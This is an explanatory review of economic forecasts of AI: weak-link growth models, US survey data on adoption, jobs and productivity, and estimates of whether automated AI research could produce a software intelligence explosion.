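With the historical setting, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been without any acceleration. Whether the last tasks can ever be automated makes no visible difference for 75 years. With the computer-industry setting, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential task always needs a person. Infinite income is impossible, so the model no longer describes an economy by then.

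The settings give such different results because of a feedback loop. More output pays for more research, research improves machines, and better machines automate more tasks, including research tasks. Jones and Tonetti measure the loop's strength with a number, Φ. If Φ is below 1, growth eventually settles at Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is the population growth rate. The historical setting gives Φ = 0.95, so with population growth of 1%, economic growth approaches 19% a year, but weak links make this take a very long time. The computer-industry setting gives a Φ of about 2, and any value above 1 leads to an explosion. So even in this cautious model, weak links mainly delay fast growth.

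How long bottlenecks postpone an explosion in growth depends on uncertain inputs. To measure the share of tasks machines did in each decade, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool to list the essential tasks in an industry and estimate when each was automated. They call this "heroic". They also mark the draft as preliminary, and its numbers have changed. The March 2026 draft puts growth in 2040 at just under 10% in the fastest scenario, while the version discussed in Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) has 13%. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces the gap between economists and AI researchers largely to how seriously each group takes weak links. Both of Jones and Tonetti's settings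 base their speeds on machines that people have already built. This is reasonable as economic history, but it gives someone who expects AI to improve far faster than computers did no reason to change their mind.

### Acemoglu's estimate of 2024

The best-known low estimate of AI's effect on the economy covers a much shorter period. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which he first circulated in 2024, applied a result called Hulten's theorem. It implies that the gain in productivity is roughly the share of the economy's tasks that a technology affects, multiplied by the average cost saving in those tasks. His calculation had four inputs:

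1. AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic value.
2. Automating those tasks would pay within ten years in 23% of cases, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
3. AI would save about 27% of the labour costs of those tasks.
4. Labour is only part of the cost of doing a task, so the total saving would be about 14%.

Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a rise in total factor productivity of 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.1% a year. Acemoglu then lowered the figure to 0.53%, arguing that the experiments used to estimate the cost savings had involved tasks that were easy for AI to learn.

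The first three inputs are out of date. The 20% came from ratings, published in 2023, of what language models could help with at the time. The 23% came from a study of when computer vision was worth its cost, but MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the cost of running a model of given quality has been falling roughly tenfold a year. The savings came from early experiments in which people used a chatbot as an assistant, whereas AI agents can now carry out whole pieces of work, such as writing and testing a program. Suppose that AI affects 40% of tasks, that automation is worth its cost in 60% of them, and that it cuts total costs by 30%. The same multiplication then gives 7.2% over ten years, eleven times Acemoglu's result. In 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of his inputs and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, which is close to the rate in this illustration.

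Even with better inputs, the method would be limited, because Hulten's theorem is an approximation for fairly small changes to an existing economy and the calculation counts only savings on work that people already do. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical essay, objects that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but leaves out the most important channels. An estimate of this kind could be right about the effects of cheaper office work over ten years without covering the effects of AI that invents new technologies.

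### Cowen's case for a slow takeoff

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, reaches a similar conclusion from a more optimistic view of the technology. In his February 2025 post *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, he says that none of his argument depends on doubts about what AI models will be able to do.

He begins with the cost disease. Inefficient sectors have come to make up more of the economy, so much of American GDP now comes from government and the industries it subsidises, and he argues that these will be slow to use AI well. He gives university faculty senates as an example. As AI improves, the remaining human steps become more of a constraint. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the number reaching patients would be limited by how fast the Food and Drug Administration approved them. Where people and AI systems work together, the people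 will soon be the weakest members of the team. Most users could not tell directly how much better one very capable model was than its predecessor, so much of the extra intelligence would be wasted.

Cowen guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year to economic growth. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) describes a keynote talk showing that he still held this view in the middle of 2026. He expected AI to raise growth from 2% to only about 2.5% because of human bottlenecks. Few people would notice the difference from one year to the next, but after 50 years it would make a country more than a quarter richer than it would otherwise have been.

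He bases this number on the historical record rather than a growth model, because he thinks the standard models give no reliable answers about AI. He compares AI to a piece of *Star Trek* technology that has fallen into the backyard and that people must work out how to combine with everything else they do. Growth has stayed surprisingly close to 2% through enormous technological change. He admits he cannot explain why, and anyone else who cannot should hesitate to predict something very different. Financial markets were not pricing in a rapid transformation either. The steadiness of growth is a good reason for caution, but it covers only the period since modern growth began. Incomes hardly grew at all for most of history, and someone reasoning from that record in 1700 would have wrongly ruled out 2% growth.

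Cowen's examples also involve work that has to pass through a particular institution. Drug approval limits the supply of legal medicines, but it doesn't limit what an AI company can do with its own systems on its own computers, where there may be few people to slow the work down. Models of AI research speeding itself up describe that setting, and they have other bottlenecks, such as the computing power needed for experiments.

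### Robots that build robots

If physical work is the bottleneck, growth depends on how quickly machines can take it over. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a research note from Forethought, describes a loop in which robot factories build more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar expect this loop to start after an intelligence explosion and to run more slowly, at least at first. Data on physical work is expensive to collect, and building millions of robots takes years, whereas a company can run millions of copies of a new AI model as soon as training ends.

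At first people would still do the physical work, while AI systems watched each worker through sensors and gave constant advice. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could double the output of individual workers, that better-run firms could triple it, and that office workers moving into manual jobs could double it again. Together these would increase physical output roughly tenfold. They add that regulation and people's willingness to adapt would affect how fast this happened, and critics would expect these factors to stretch the change over decades.

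Robots would then replace the human workers, and growth would depend on how quickly the robots could double their own stock. Davidson and Hadshar estimate this doubling time in two ways. First, American manufacturing produces goods each year worth about half as much as its factories and equipment, so putting all that output into new factories and equipment would double the stock in about two years. Superhuman management might shorten this to one year. Second, a humanoid robot that cost $100,000 and worked day and night at twice the pace of an average labourer would do about $240,000 of work a year and pay for itself in five months. Including the cost of new factories, and the extra cost of building them quickly, lengthens this estimate to one or two years, and savings on human engineers shorten it to about one. For comparison, the world's stock of factory robots most recently took six years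 to double.

The growth would also accelerate, because industries learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. Based on the experience of other industries, the note estimates that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the doubling time halves. If the doubling time halved after every three doublings, the first three would take three years, the next three a year and a half, the three after that nine months, and so on. After 18 doublings, which would take just under six years, the number of robots would be doubling every six days. The fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots that companies had built when the note appeared would have become about 26 billion.

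Nothing in physics obviously forbids this. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so complex systems can copy themselves quickly. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that raw materials will stop the process, since shortages have never capped economic growth and animal bodies show how much can be built from carbon, oxygen and nitrogen. They expect energy to set the limit. Five percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth could power about 100 trillion robots that each needed as much power as a human body.

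The weak-link model suggests that the note's calculation is most likely to fail on the slowest input. A robot needs motors, bearings, chips and the machines that make all of them, and the whole stock can double only as fast as the slowest of these. Its authors acknowledge that a single type of equipment that resists getting cheaper could hold back everything else. They call the note rough and say they have less confidence than usual in its methods. Still, it shows that physical work can be a bottleneck without our knowing how long it will remain one. Later work from Forethought, Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discusses the case for weekly doublings and the natural resources that might prevent them.

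### GATE

*GATE* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, is the most detailed model on the fast side. In the model, investment in chips and research produces computing power, which lets AI do a growing share of the economy's tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. Once AI can do a task, the number of "digital workers" assigned to it depends only on how much computing power society devotes to it.

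GATE also has weak links, since it restricts elasticities between tasks to values below 1, as Jones and Tonetti do. Its default scenario still produced 23% growth in world output for 2027, according to Empiricrafting's sceptical discussion of the model, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. Several assumptions make such fast growth possible.

- Enough computing power automates every task, so no permanent weak link remains.
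- By default, workers who lose one job to AI move at once to tasks that still need people. Epoch AI's researchers acknowledge that this makes bottlenecks relatively weak. Users can switch to the opposite extreme, in which displaced workers never find other work.
- Software alone can replace people in all tasks, although Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* admits that in practice it would often need robots or other equipment.
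- An imaginary planner, who by default knows in advance how automation will unfold, divides all output between consumption and investment in the best possible way.

The planner has an especially large effect. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* puts the optimal investment in AI for 2025 at $25 trillion, about half of what all the world's workers earn in a year. OpenAI's Stargate project, one of the largest in existence, amounted to $500 billion. Actual investment was far below the planner's, so the 23% describes what an economy might do if it invested on the planner's scale and was certain of the return. Users can add uncertainty about how far automation will go, which makes the planner more cautious. GATE also leaves out some sources of growth, especially any progress AI might bring to other technologies. Its designers recommend it for general patterns and warn that its numerical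 predictions are much less reliable.

### Output and danger

Jones and Tonetti's model and GATE both use an elasticity below 1, but Jones and Tonetti's produces growth of 2.5% in 2075 and GATE produces 23% in 2027. The gap comes mostly from different assumptions about how soon machines can do the remaining tasks and how much people will spend on automating them. Comparing such models shows which assumptions a forecast depends on. The models also rule out the simple inference from brilliant software to a transformed economy. They cannot show when machines will take over the last human tasks, because no economy has reached that point, so there is no data on it.

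Even a firm ceiling on GDP would not settle how dangerous AI could become. GDP adds up everything people pay for, so a shortage of kindergarten teachers can hold it down, but that shortage would not stop a government from building drones or a company from training a more capable model. Infinitely productive software might add only 2% to GDP, yet Jones warns that someone with an AI superhuman at software engineering could hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

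Jones argues that weak links "may actually speed up the risks" while delaying the benefits, and the formula from the worked example shows why. With an elasticity of 0.5, making a step that accounts for 5% of the work ten times as productive raises total output by about 5%, but cutting its productivity to a tenth lowers total output by 31%. When every step is essential, the economy loses far more from one step failing than it gains from one improving, so an attacker needs to find only one badly defended step.

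Attackers have weak links as well. Someone who wants to release a pathogen has to grow it first, and laboratory work that AI cannot help with would delay them much as it delays a drug company. But an attack on a bank's computers may involve no physical step.

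## Surveys and economic data on how far AI has spread

Growth models depend on guesses about how quickly people will adopt AI. Four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, researchers can also measure adoption, at least in the United States. Most working-age Americans now use generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code, but it still assists with only a small part of their work.

### Users and hours

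In August 2024, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on this finding to argue that most people use AI lightly. In July 2025, the AI Futures Project replied that the hours would rise quickly.

The finding comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, which the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming now run every quarter. About 5,000 people aged 18 to 64 answer each wave online, for a small payment. They belong to a commercial panel, which is not a random sample of the population, so the researchers select and weight them to match the government's main household survey of employment. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the results also agree closely with official figures on hours worked and earnings.

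The newest published survey wave is from the second quarter of 2026. In the table, the share of all adults who use generative AI comes from Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*. The work figures come from the St. Louis Fed's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, and the longer series on time savings comes from *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*.

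| Measure | Early wave | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI for any purpose | 44.6% (third quarter of 2024) | 61.8% |
| Employed adults who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% (third quarter of 2024) | 39.2% |
| Work hours in which it assisted | 4.1% (about the same time) | 6.3% |
| Work hours it saved | 1.4% (fourth quarter of 2024) | 2.2% |

The researchers originally reported 40%, but the series now gives 44.6% for the same quarter, so later figures are best compared with 44.6%. Hours of use have risen by about half since that quarter. That is fast for a change in working habits, but workers still spend more than nine tenths of their working time without using AI.

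Counts of users make AI look more widespread than counts of hours do, because one chatbot query is enough to make someone a user. At the mid-2026 rates, 39 out of 100 employees who each work 40 hours a week would use generative AI for work in a given week. It would assist with about 250 of the group's 4,000 hours, or a little over six hours per user, and save each user about two hours. Other surveys also find that frequent use is much rarer than occasional use. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62% of Americans used generative AI in May 2026, but only a quarter of those users did so every day. One team found a recent fall in AI use at work, while Gallup and Bick's team found continued growth.

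The estimate of time saved would understate the savings of a small group of people who had handed most of their work to AI. The researchers ask people who used AI at work how many extra hours they would have needed to do the same work without it, and the highest possible answer is "more than 4". A programmer whose AI agents did a week's work overnight would therefore give the same answer as someone who saved five hours. The question is better suited to smaller savings, such as those from a chatbot that helps with emails.

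Since August 2025 the survey has also asked about particular tasks. Each worker sees the ten most important tasks in their occupation, picks the ones they do, and says which of those they do with AI. Bick and colleagues call the pattern "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers use AI, but no task is done with AI by more than 70% of the people who do it. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) adds that at least half of workers use AI on fewer than 3% of tasks.

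These results partly support Narayanan and Kapoor. People who do nearly the same work and could use the same models differ widely in whether they use them, so the models' limits cannot fully explain the differences. But the study also suggests that people may use AI for more tasks even if the models don't improve. Experienced users apply AI to more of their tasks, and people whose work includes a task well suited to AI are more likely to use it for their other tasks too. Bick and colleagues think that learning to use AI may take a one-time effort, after which each further use takes little.

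### Why firm surveys disagree

Estimates of the share of businesses that use AI range from a quarter to nearly nine tenths. The lowest come from the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which covers 1.2 million businesses. The Bureau contacts 200,000 of them every two weeks, reaching each one about every twelve weeks. At the end of 2025, about 20,000 replied to each round.

In September 2023, 3.7% of businesses told the U.S. Census Bureau that they had used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services, and by late 2025 about 10% did. The Bureau then asked about AI in any business function, and the figure rose sharply to between 17% and 18%. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tracks the Census results, puts it at 24.6% in early October 2026. The Bureau changed the question again two weeks later. Willison (2026) found in *The U.S. Census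 Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that an executive order had led the Bureau to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", with the old name in brackets. The new wording seems to have made little difference, since 25.0% of businesses reported using the technology in the survey ending on 1 November.

Other sources give much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's survey of American executives. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites a survey by the consultancy McKinsey and payment records from the business-spending company Ramp.

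| Source | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, November 2026 | 25% | Businesses that used AI in the past two weeks |
| Census Bureau, businesses with 250 or more employees, October 2026 | 41% | The same, averaged over six surveys |
| Ramp, September 2026 | 56% | Businesses in Ramp's records that paid for an AI product that month |
| Yotzov and colleagues, early 2026 | 69% | Firms in four countries whose executives report AI use |
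| Atlanta Fed, November 2025 | 78% | Share of the labour force working at firms that use AI |
| McKinsey, mid-2026 | Nearly 90% | Respondents whose organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function |

Allen thinks the largest differences come from whom each survey counts. Suppose a town has nine shops with five workers each and a factory with 455, and only the factory uses AI. Then 10% of the town's firms use AI, but 91% of its workers work at a firm that does. In the United States, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of firms but 56% of employment, and they use AI the most. In Census Bureau data, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) finds that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when each firm counts in proportion to its employees. McKinsey's sample leans further towards large organisations, as 36% of its respondents work at ones with revenue above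 a billion dollars.

The Census series is the best guide to AI use among American businesses because it is large, frequent and closer to a cross-section of all firms. Under the question introduced in November 2025, the share using AI rose from 17.3% to 24.6% in less than a year. Firms have become fairly good at predicting their own adoption. TechInformed describes a study by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis in which just over 20% of businesses at the end of 2025 expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% did. Two years earlier, firms had expected use to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%.

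These percentages don't measure how much a firm relies on AI. Yotzov and colleagues found that more than two thirds of executives regularly use AI, but for an average of only an hour and a half a week. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that firms in the top tenth for AI use generate 8.3 times as many output tokens (chunks of text produced by a model) per active user as typical firms. More text doesn't necessarily mean more useful work, but the difference is large enough that the average firm is a poor guide to the firms that use AI most.

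### Workers who do not wait for their employers

Individuals can also adopt AI without a decision by their employer. Besides the survey of doctors who use ChatGPT, the AI Futures Project cited a 2024 study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in one year. Both professions are heavily regulated, which should have slowed adoption. The project added that all such numbers were the lowest they would ever be.

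The surveys are old, but they are still evidence against the idea that people in cautious professions must wait years for permission to use AI. They are weaker evidence that the professions have changed, because a lawyer who asks a chatbot to shorten an email and one who has it draft every contract both count as users.

In late 2025, about 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, while only 18% of firms used any AI. Much of this gap would exist even if every worker had their employer's permission to use AI, because a large firm employs many people but counts as only one firm. Allen notes that early surveys did find employees using AI without their managers' knowledge or approval. He doubts that this still explains much of the difference, because so many executives now say that their firms use AI.

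In the task study, Bick and colleagues compared actual AI use with published scores that predict which jobs AI could affect. Clerical and administrative workers use AI less than the scores predict, perhaps because of compliance and data privacy rules or limited technical skills. Workers in jobs with a lot of autonomy use it more than predicted. This fits both accounts of diffusion, because people who control how they work can adopt a tool at once, while an institution can hold back workers without that control.

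### Jobs

So far AI has had little visible effect on total employment. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, compares two Census Bureau surveys that asked businesses how AI had affected their number of employees over the previous six months. In the survey from November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% reported no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease. The figures were almost the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI.

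The result is reassuring about layoffs, but most of the surveyed firms did not use AI, so they had little to report. A firm may also not count a vacancy it never advertised as an effect on employment. The survey also would not show a shift from one kind of worker to another if the total number of workers stayed the same.

Some reviews of the wider research find hints of such a shift. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review by Federal Reserve staff, describes the effects on the labour market so far as small and mixed, with some evidence of an effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. *What is really happening to jobs?*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), also judges the overall effect small but says AI may partly explain a hard job market for new graduates. A review from Brookings,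 a Washington research institution, calls claims of harm to particular groups of workers premature. This disagreement is hard to resolve because many things besides AI affect how many graduates firms hire in a given year.

### Why software engineers still have jobs

Software engineering is a demanding test for the normal technology view, because AI is very capable at it, engineers adopted AI exceptionally quickly, and few regulations restrict its use. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) argues that better AI has not caused mass layoffs even in this field, and that most other professions are likely to have more protection.

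Narayanan and Kapoor describe software development as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". Engineers decide what to build, write the code, and turn it into a product that people can depend on. AI greatly reduces the work of writing code, but they think better models alone will not be enough to automate the decisions and delivery. They give the example of a chief executive who builds a prototype in an afternoon and overlooks the 90% of the work that remains. The argument resembles the weak-link models, with decisions and delivery as the slow steps.

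Much of the evidence offered for slow adoption concerns companies that blamed layoffs on AI when they had other reasons. The payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, and its founder credited AI with making smaller teams possible. But Block had more than tripled its workforce during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Snap, the owner of Snapchat, also cited AI when it cut about 1,000 jobs, but an activist investor had already demanded savings. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives around the world, 21% had made large job cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2% had done so because of AI they had put to use.

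Narayanan and Kapoor also use layoff notices filed in New York. Since March 2025, the state has required companies that file notice of a mass layoff to say whether AI was a reason. More than 160 companies filed in the first full year, and none cited AI. By late May 2026, one company, Nespresso, had cited it, for 46 of the about 25,000 workers covered by all the notices. These legal filings are harder to dismiss than press statements, though a company may still prefer not to report AI as a reason.

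A more basic limitation of the layoff filings, which Narayanan and Kapoor point out themselves, is that they don't count people whom companies never hired. Research finds that AI reduces employment more by slowing hiring than by causing dismissals, since experienced staff have the knowledge needed to use AI well and are expensive to replace. The evidence is therefore strong against sudden mass dismissals in software, but it does not show whether the profession will need as many newcomers.

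Modest effects on employment are poor evidence that AI adoption is slow, because software engineers took up AI very quickly and mostly kept their jobs. Inside an AI company, the same engineers could be producing better AI much faster than before, even if their number hasn't changed.

### Productivity and the data-centre boom

AI's effect should eventually show up in productivity statistics, whatever happens to jobs. American productivity has grown by about 2.2% a year since the middle of 2022, faster than in the 2010s, according to the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a policy research organisation. AI probably didn't start the acceleration, which began before ChatGPT was released and while investment in AI was still small. The acceleration also coincided with a burst of new businesses and job changes as the pandemic eased. Carollo and colleagues agree that the pickup mostly predates generative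 AI, though EIG thinks AI may have started to contribute since then.

In the household survey, the share of work hours that AI saves has been rising by about half a percentage point a year. If workers turned all the saved time into extra output, AI would be adding roughly that much to annual productivity growth, which matches Cowen's guess. But nine in ten of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years. Workers may be spending the saved time on breaks or on tasks that add little, and managers could easily miss a gain of 1% or 2%. The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

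Official statistics cannot yet isolate AI's contribution. In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, Highfill and Samuels estimate AI's effect indirectly from industry data because the American national accounts have no separate line for it. Their main model suggests that AI raises productivity, but the result is less robust under different assumptions about when AI became widespread.

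Building the equipment for AI has had a clearer effect on the economy than using it. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, simulates the boom in data centres with the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their computers exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumes that companies import about three quarters of this, and imports do not add to American GDP. He estimates that the construction boom alone raised GDP by only about 0.3%, and that the boom and the accompanying rise in share prices together raised it by about 0.6%.

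These estimates cover extra demand, such as wages for builders and spending by people whose shares have risen. By design, they exclude productivity gains from using AI, so the 0.3% does not measure how useful AI is. Furman believes productivity gains are beginning to appear but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

### A sixteenfold rise in capability

Meanwhile, AI has become much better at paid work. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to measure how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time did so on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. It also reported scores of about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

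Over nearly the same period, the share of American businesses using AI rose from 17.3% to 25.0%. The objection to the fast-takeoff agenda predicts this combination of a steep rise in capability and a steady rise in use, but the combination fits the decoupling reply equally well.

However, the two trends are not directly comparable. An agent that still fails on most projects has the reliability problem that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, so much of the index's rise may have had little commercial value. Freelance projects also resemble the middle of Narayanan and Kapoor's sandwich, because the client has already decided what they want. Claude Fable 5.2 appeared in November 2026, after the period the household and productivity data cover, so those data cannot reflect its effects on work.

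### Two curves through the same data

Lee Vinsel, who studies how people adopt technologies, sees nothing unusual in the pattern of AI adoption so far. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), a talk to historians, he describes adoption as a social process in which information spreads and people learn. Hype encourages experiments, and a few enthusiasts show others what a tool can do. Most people wait until a tool is plainly useful and easy to use, and drop it if it does not help them. Vinsel accepts that AI is useful, including for historical research, but he thinks its usefulness has to become common knowledge before most people will change how they work.

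His description fits the survey evidence, especially the finding that experience with one task leads people to try others. But ordinary adoption can speed up. Once enough people have seen that a tool works, the cautious majority may follow within a few years, and no one can tell from slow growth among early users when that will happen.

The data on time savings so far fit a change that takes decades about as well as one that takes a few years. AI saved 1.41% of American work hours in the fourth quarter of 2024 and 2.17% in the second quarter of 2026. If the share keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year, it will reach 10% in late 2041. If it keeps rising by the same proportion, about 33% a year, it will reach 10% in 2031. For the third quarter of 2025, halfway through the period, linear growth implies 1.79% and exponential growth implies 1.75%. The survey's figure was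 1.75%, but it had been 1.81% a quarter earlier, so ordinary variation between waves is larger than the difference between the curves.

Even a longer series would provide little evidence for or against the decoupling reply. In the Census Bureau's main figure, a leading AI company counts as one business, the same as a corner shop. If AI took over all the research at every leading AI company, the national adoption rate would not change, because those companies already count as users.

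## Models of AI research speeding itself up

According to the decoupling reply, slow diffusion does not protect against an intelligence explosion inside a few AI companies. This is right only if AI companies can put their own systems to work much faster than other firms can, and if the research those systems do speeds up further research.

### Why the loop needs no diffusion

An AI company can avoid most of the delays that other firms face through internal deployment, which means using its own systems inside the company, often before or without releasing them publicly. The AI Futures Project argues that slow diffusion is much less of a concern here, because these companies are skilled and lightly regulated and can use a new model as soon as it works. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that perhaps the most important thing about advanced AI is that it can be used to speed up AI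 research.

In Narayanan and Kapoor's four-stage scheme, this loop takes place entirely within the invention stage. The next round of research can start without products, adoption or reorganisation, however long those stages take.

The resulting systems would reach the outside world through a few users in government and the military. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. It also cites contracts worth $800 million that the US Defense Department signed with four AI companies in mid-2025, more than a year earlier than the group had projected in its own scenario. The group thinks superintelligent AI could help its owners get past other obstacles, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. It accepts that industry would be slower where AI needs robots and refitted factories.

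The evidence about government is thin, since officials can sign AI contracts and use chatbots daily without changing any decision. The claim about AI companies is much stronger. In September 2026, AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion, as Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close*.

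### Better researchers and harder problems

Using AI immediately in AI research does not by itself produce an explosion, because each improvement adds to the research effort but the next is usually harder to find. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson consider what would happen if AI could do all AI research while the supply of chips stayed fixed. If progress then accelerated through better algorithms alone, the result would be a software intelligence explosion.

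The outcome depends on r, the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software quality here means the amount of research a company can get from its chips, and cumulative effort means all the research anyone has done so far.

When quality doubles, the same chips do twice as much research, but the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

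Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. If r is 2, each doubling needs 1.41 times as much work as the one before, but the workforce is twice as large, so it takes 0.71 times as long. The first three doublings then take 12, 8.5 and 6 months. If r is 0.5, the work quadruples each time while the workforce only doubles, so they take 12, 24 and 48 months. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes 12 months.

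The changes in this model happen gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI development already relies heavily on AI, and they expect a gradual increase in automation rather than a single moment when recursive self-improvement arrives. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no such moment but does not find this reassuring. Its members write that the face of Mount Everest is also gradual, but nobody would want to ski down it.

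In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper for the research organisation GovAI, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) compares a new estimate of r with earlier ones by Erdil and colleagues, Davidson and Houlden, and Ho and Whitfill. The last column of the table shows the formula's result for each central estimate if the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Estimate | Software studied | Central r | Range | Length of the tenth doubling |
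|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 43 months |
| Tadepalli | AI models at fixed tasks | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 8 months |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 4 months |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 3 months |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 19 days |

Writers on the subject focus mostly on whether r is above 1, but an explosion in this technical sense can be slow for years. With r at 1.07, ten doublings take just over eight years, compared with ten years without acceleration. With r at 1.89, they take about three and a half years. All but one of the ranges for r include 1, so the data are consistent with both acceleration and slowdown.

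All the estimates also come from a period when people did most of the research. Many copies of one model may keep having the same ideas, which is less likely among researchers with different backgrounds. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan writes that by most measures collective scientific progress has slowed even as individual researchers have become more productive, and that AI makes this worse because everyone uses the same or similar models. If he is right, r could fall as AI takes over the research.

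The formula also becomes hard to believe when doublings take only days. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), another Forethought paper, highlights the generation time, which is how long people or AI systems take to design a new model, train it and put it to work. Growth can run away mathematically only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. The paper concludes that progress would probably stop accelerating once the generation time could shrink no further. This limits how steep the curve can get, though AI might pass through several doublings before reaching the limit.

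### Efficiency and capability

Most of these models track how much research AI can do rather than how clever it is. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that this makes them models of an explosion in labour. Tadepalli illustrates why the difference matters with Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In the standard model, a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which is hard to believe.

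Tadepalli therefore treats AI research as a collection of tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of the tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but the remaining human tasks limit overall progress, as weak links do in the wider economy. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same chips over more tasks and gains no extra AI labour.

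Each kind of progress has its own r, and both values must exceed 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the logarithm of the yearly growth in AI's efficiency at fixed tasks (about 2.5-fold) by the logarithm of the growth in research staff at leading companies (about 2.4-fold). The result is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks, with a record of which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses the time horizon instead, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. If people did half the work at first, one doubling would leave them 20% and a second would leave 8%. The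 return on capability is then

r = k × s × h / ((1 − σ) × g)

Here k (1.31) describes the spread of task lengths, h (1.93) is the yearly growth of the time horizon, and s (0.46) is the part of that growth due to software rather than more chips. σ (0.61) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, taken from GATE, and g (0.86) is the growth in staff. The result is about 3.5, well above 1.

All of these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of them from plausible ranges. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. In another 37%, only capability improved fast enough. Tadepalli warns that the 49% figure is not the probability of an explosion.

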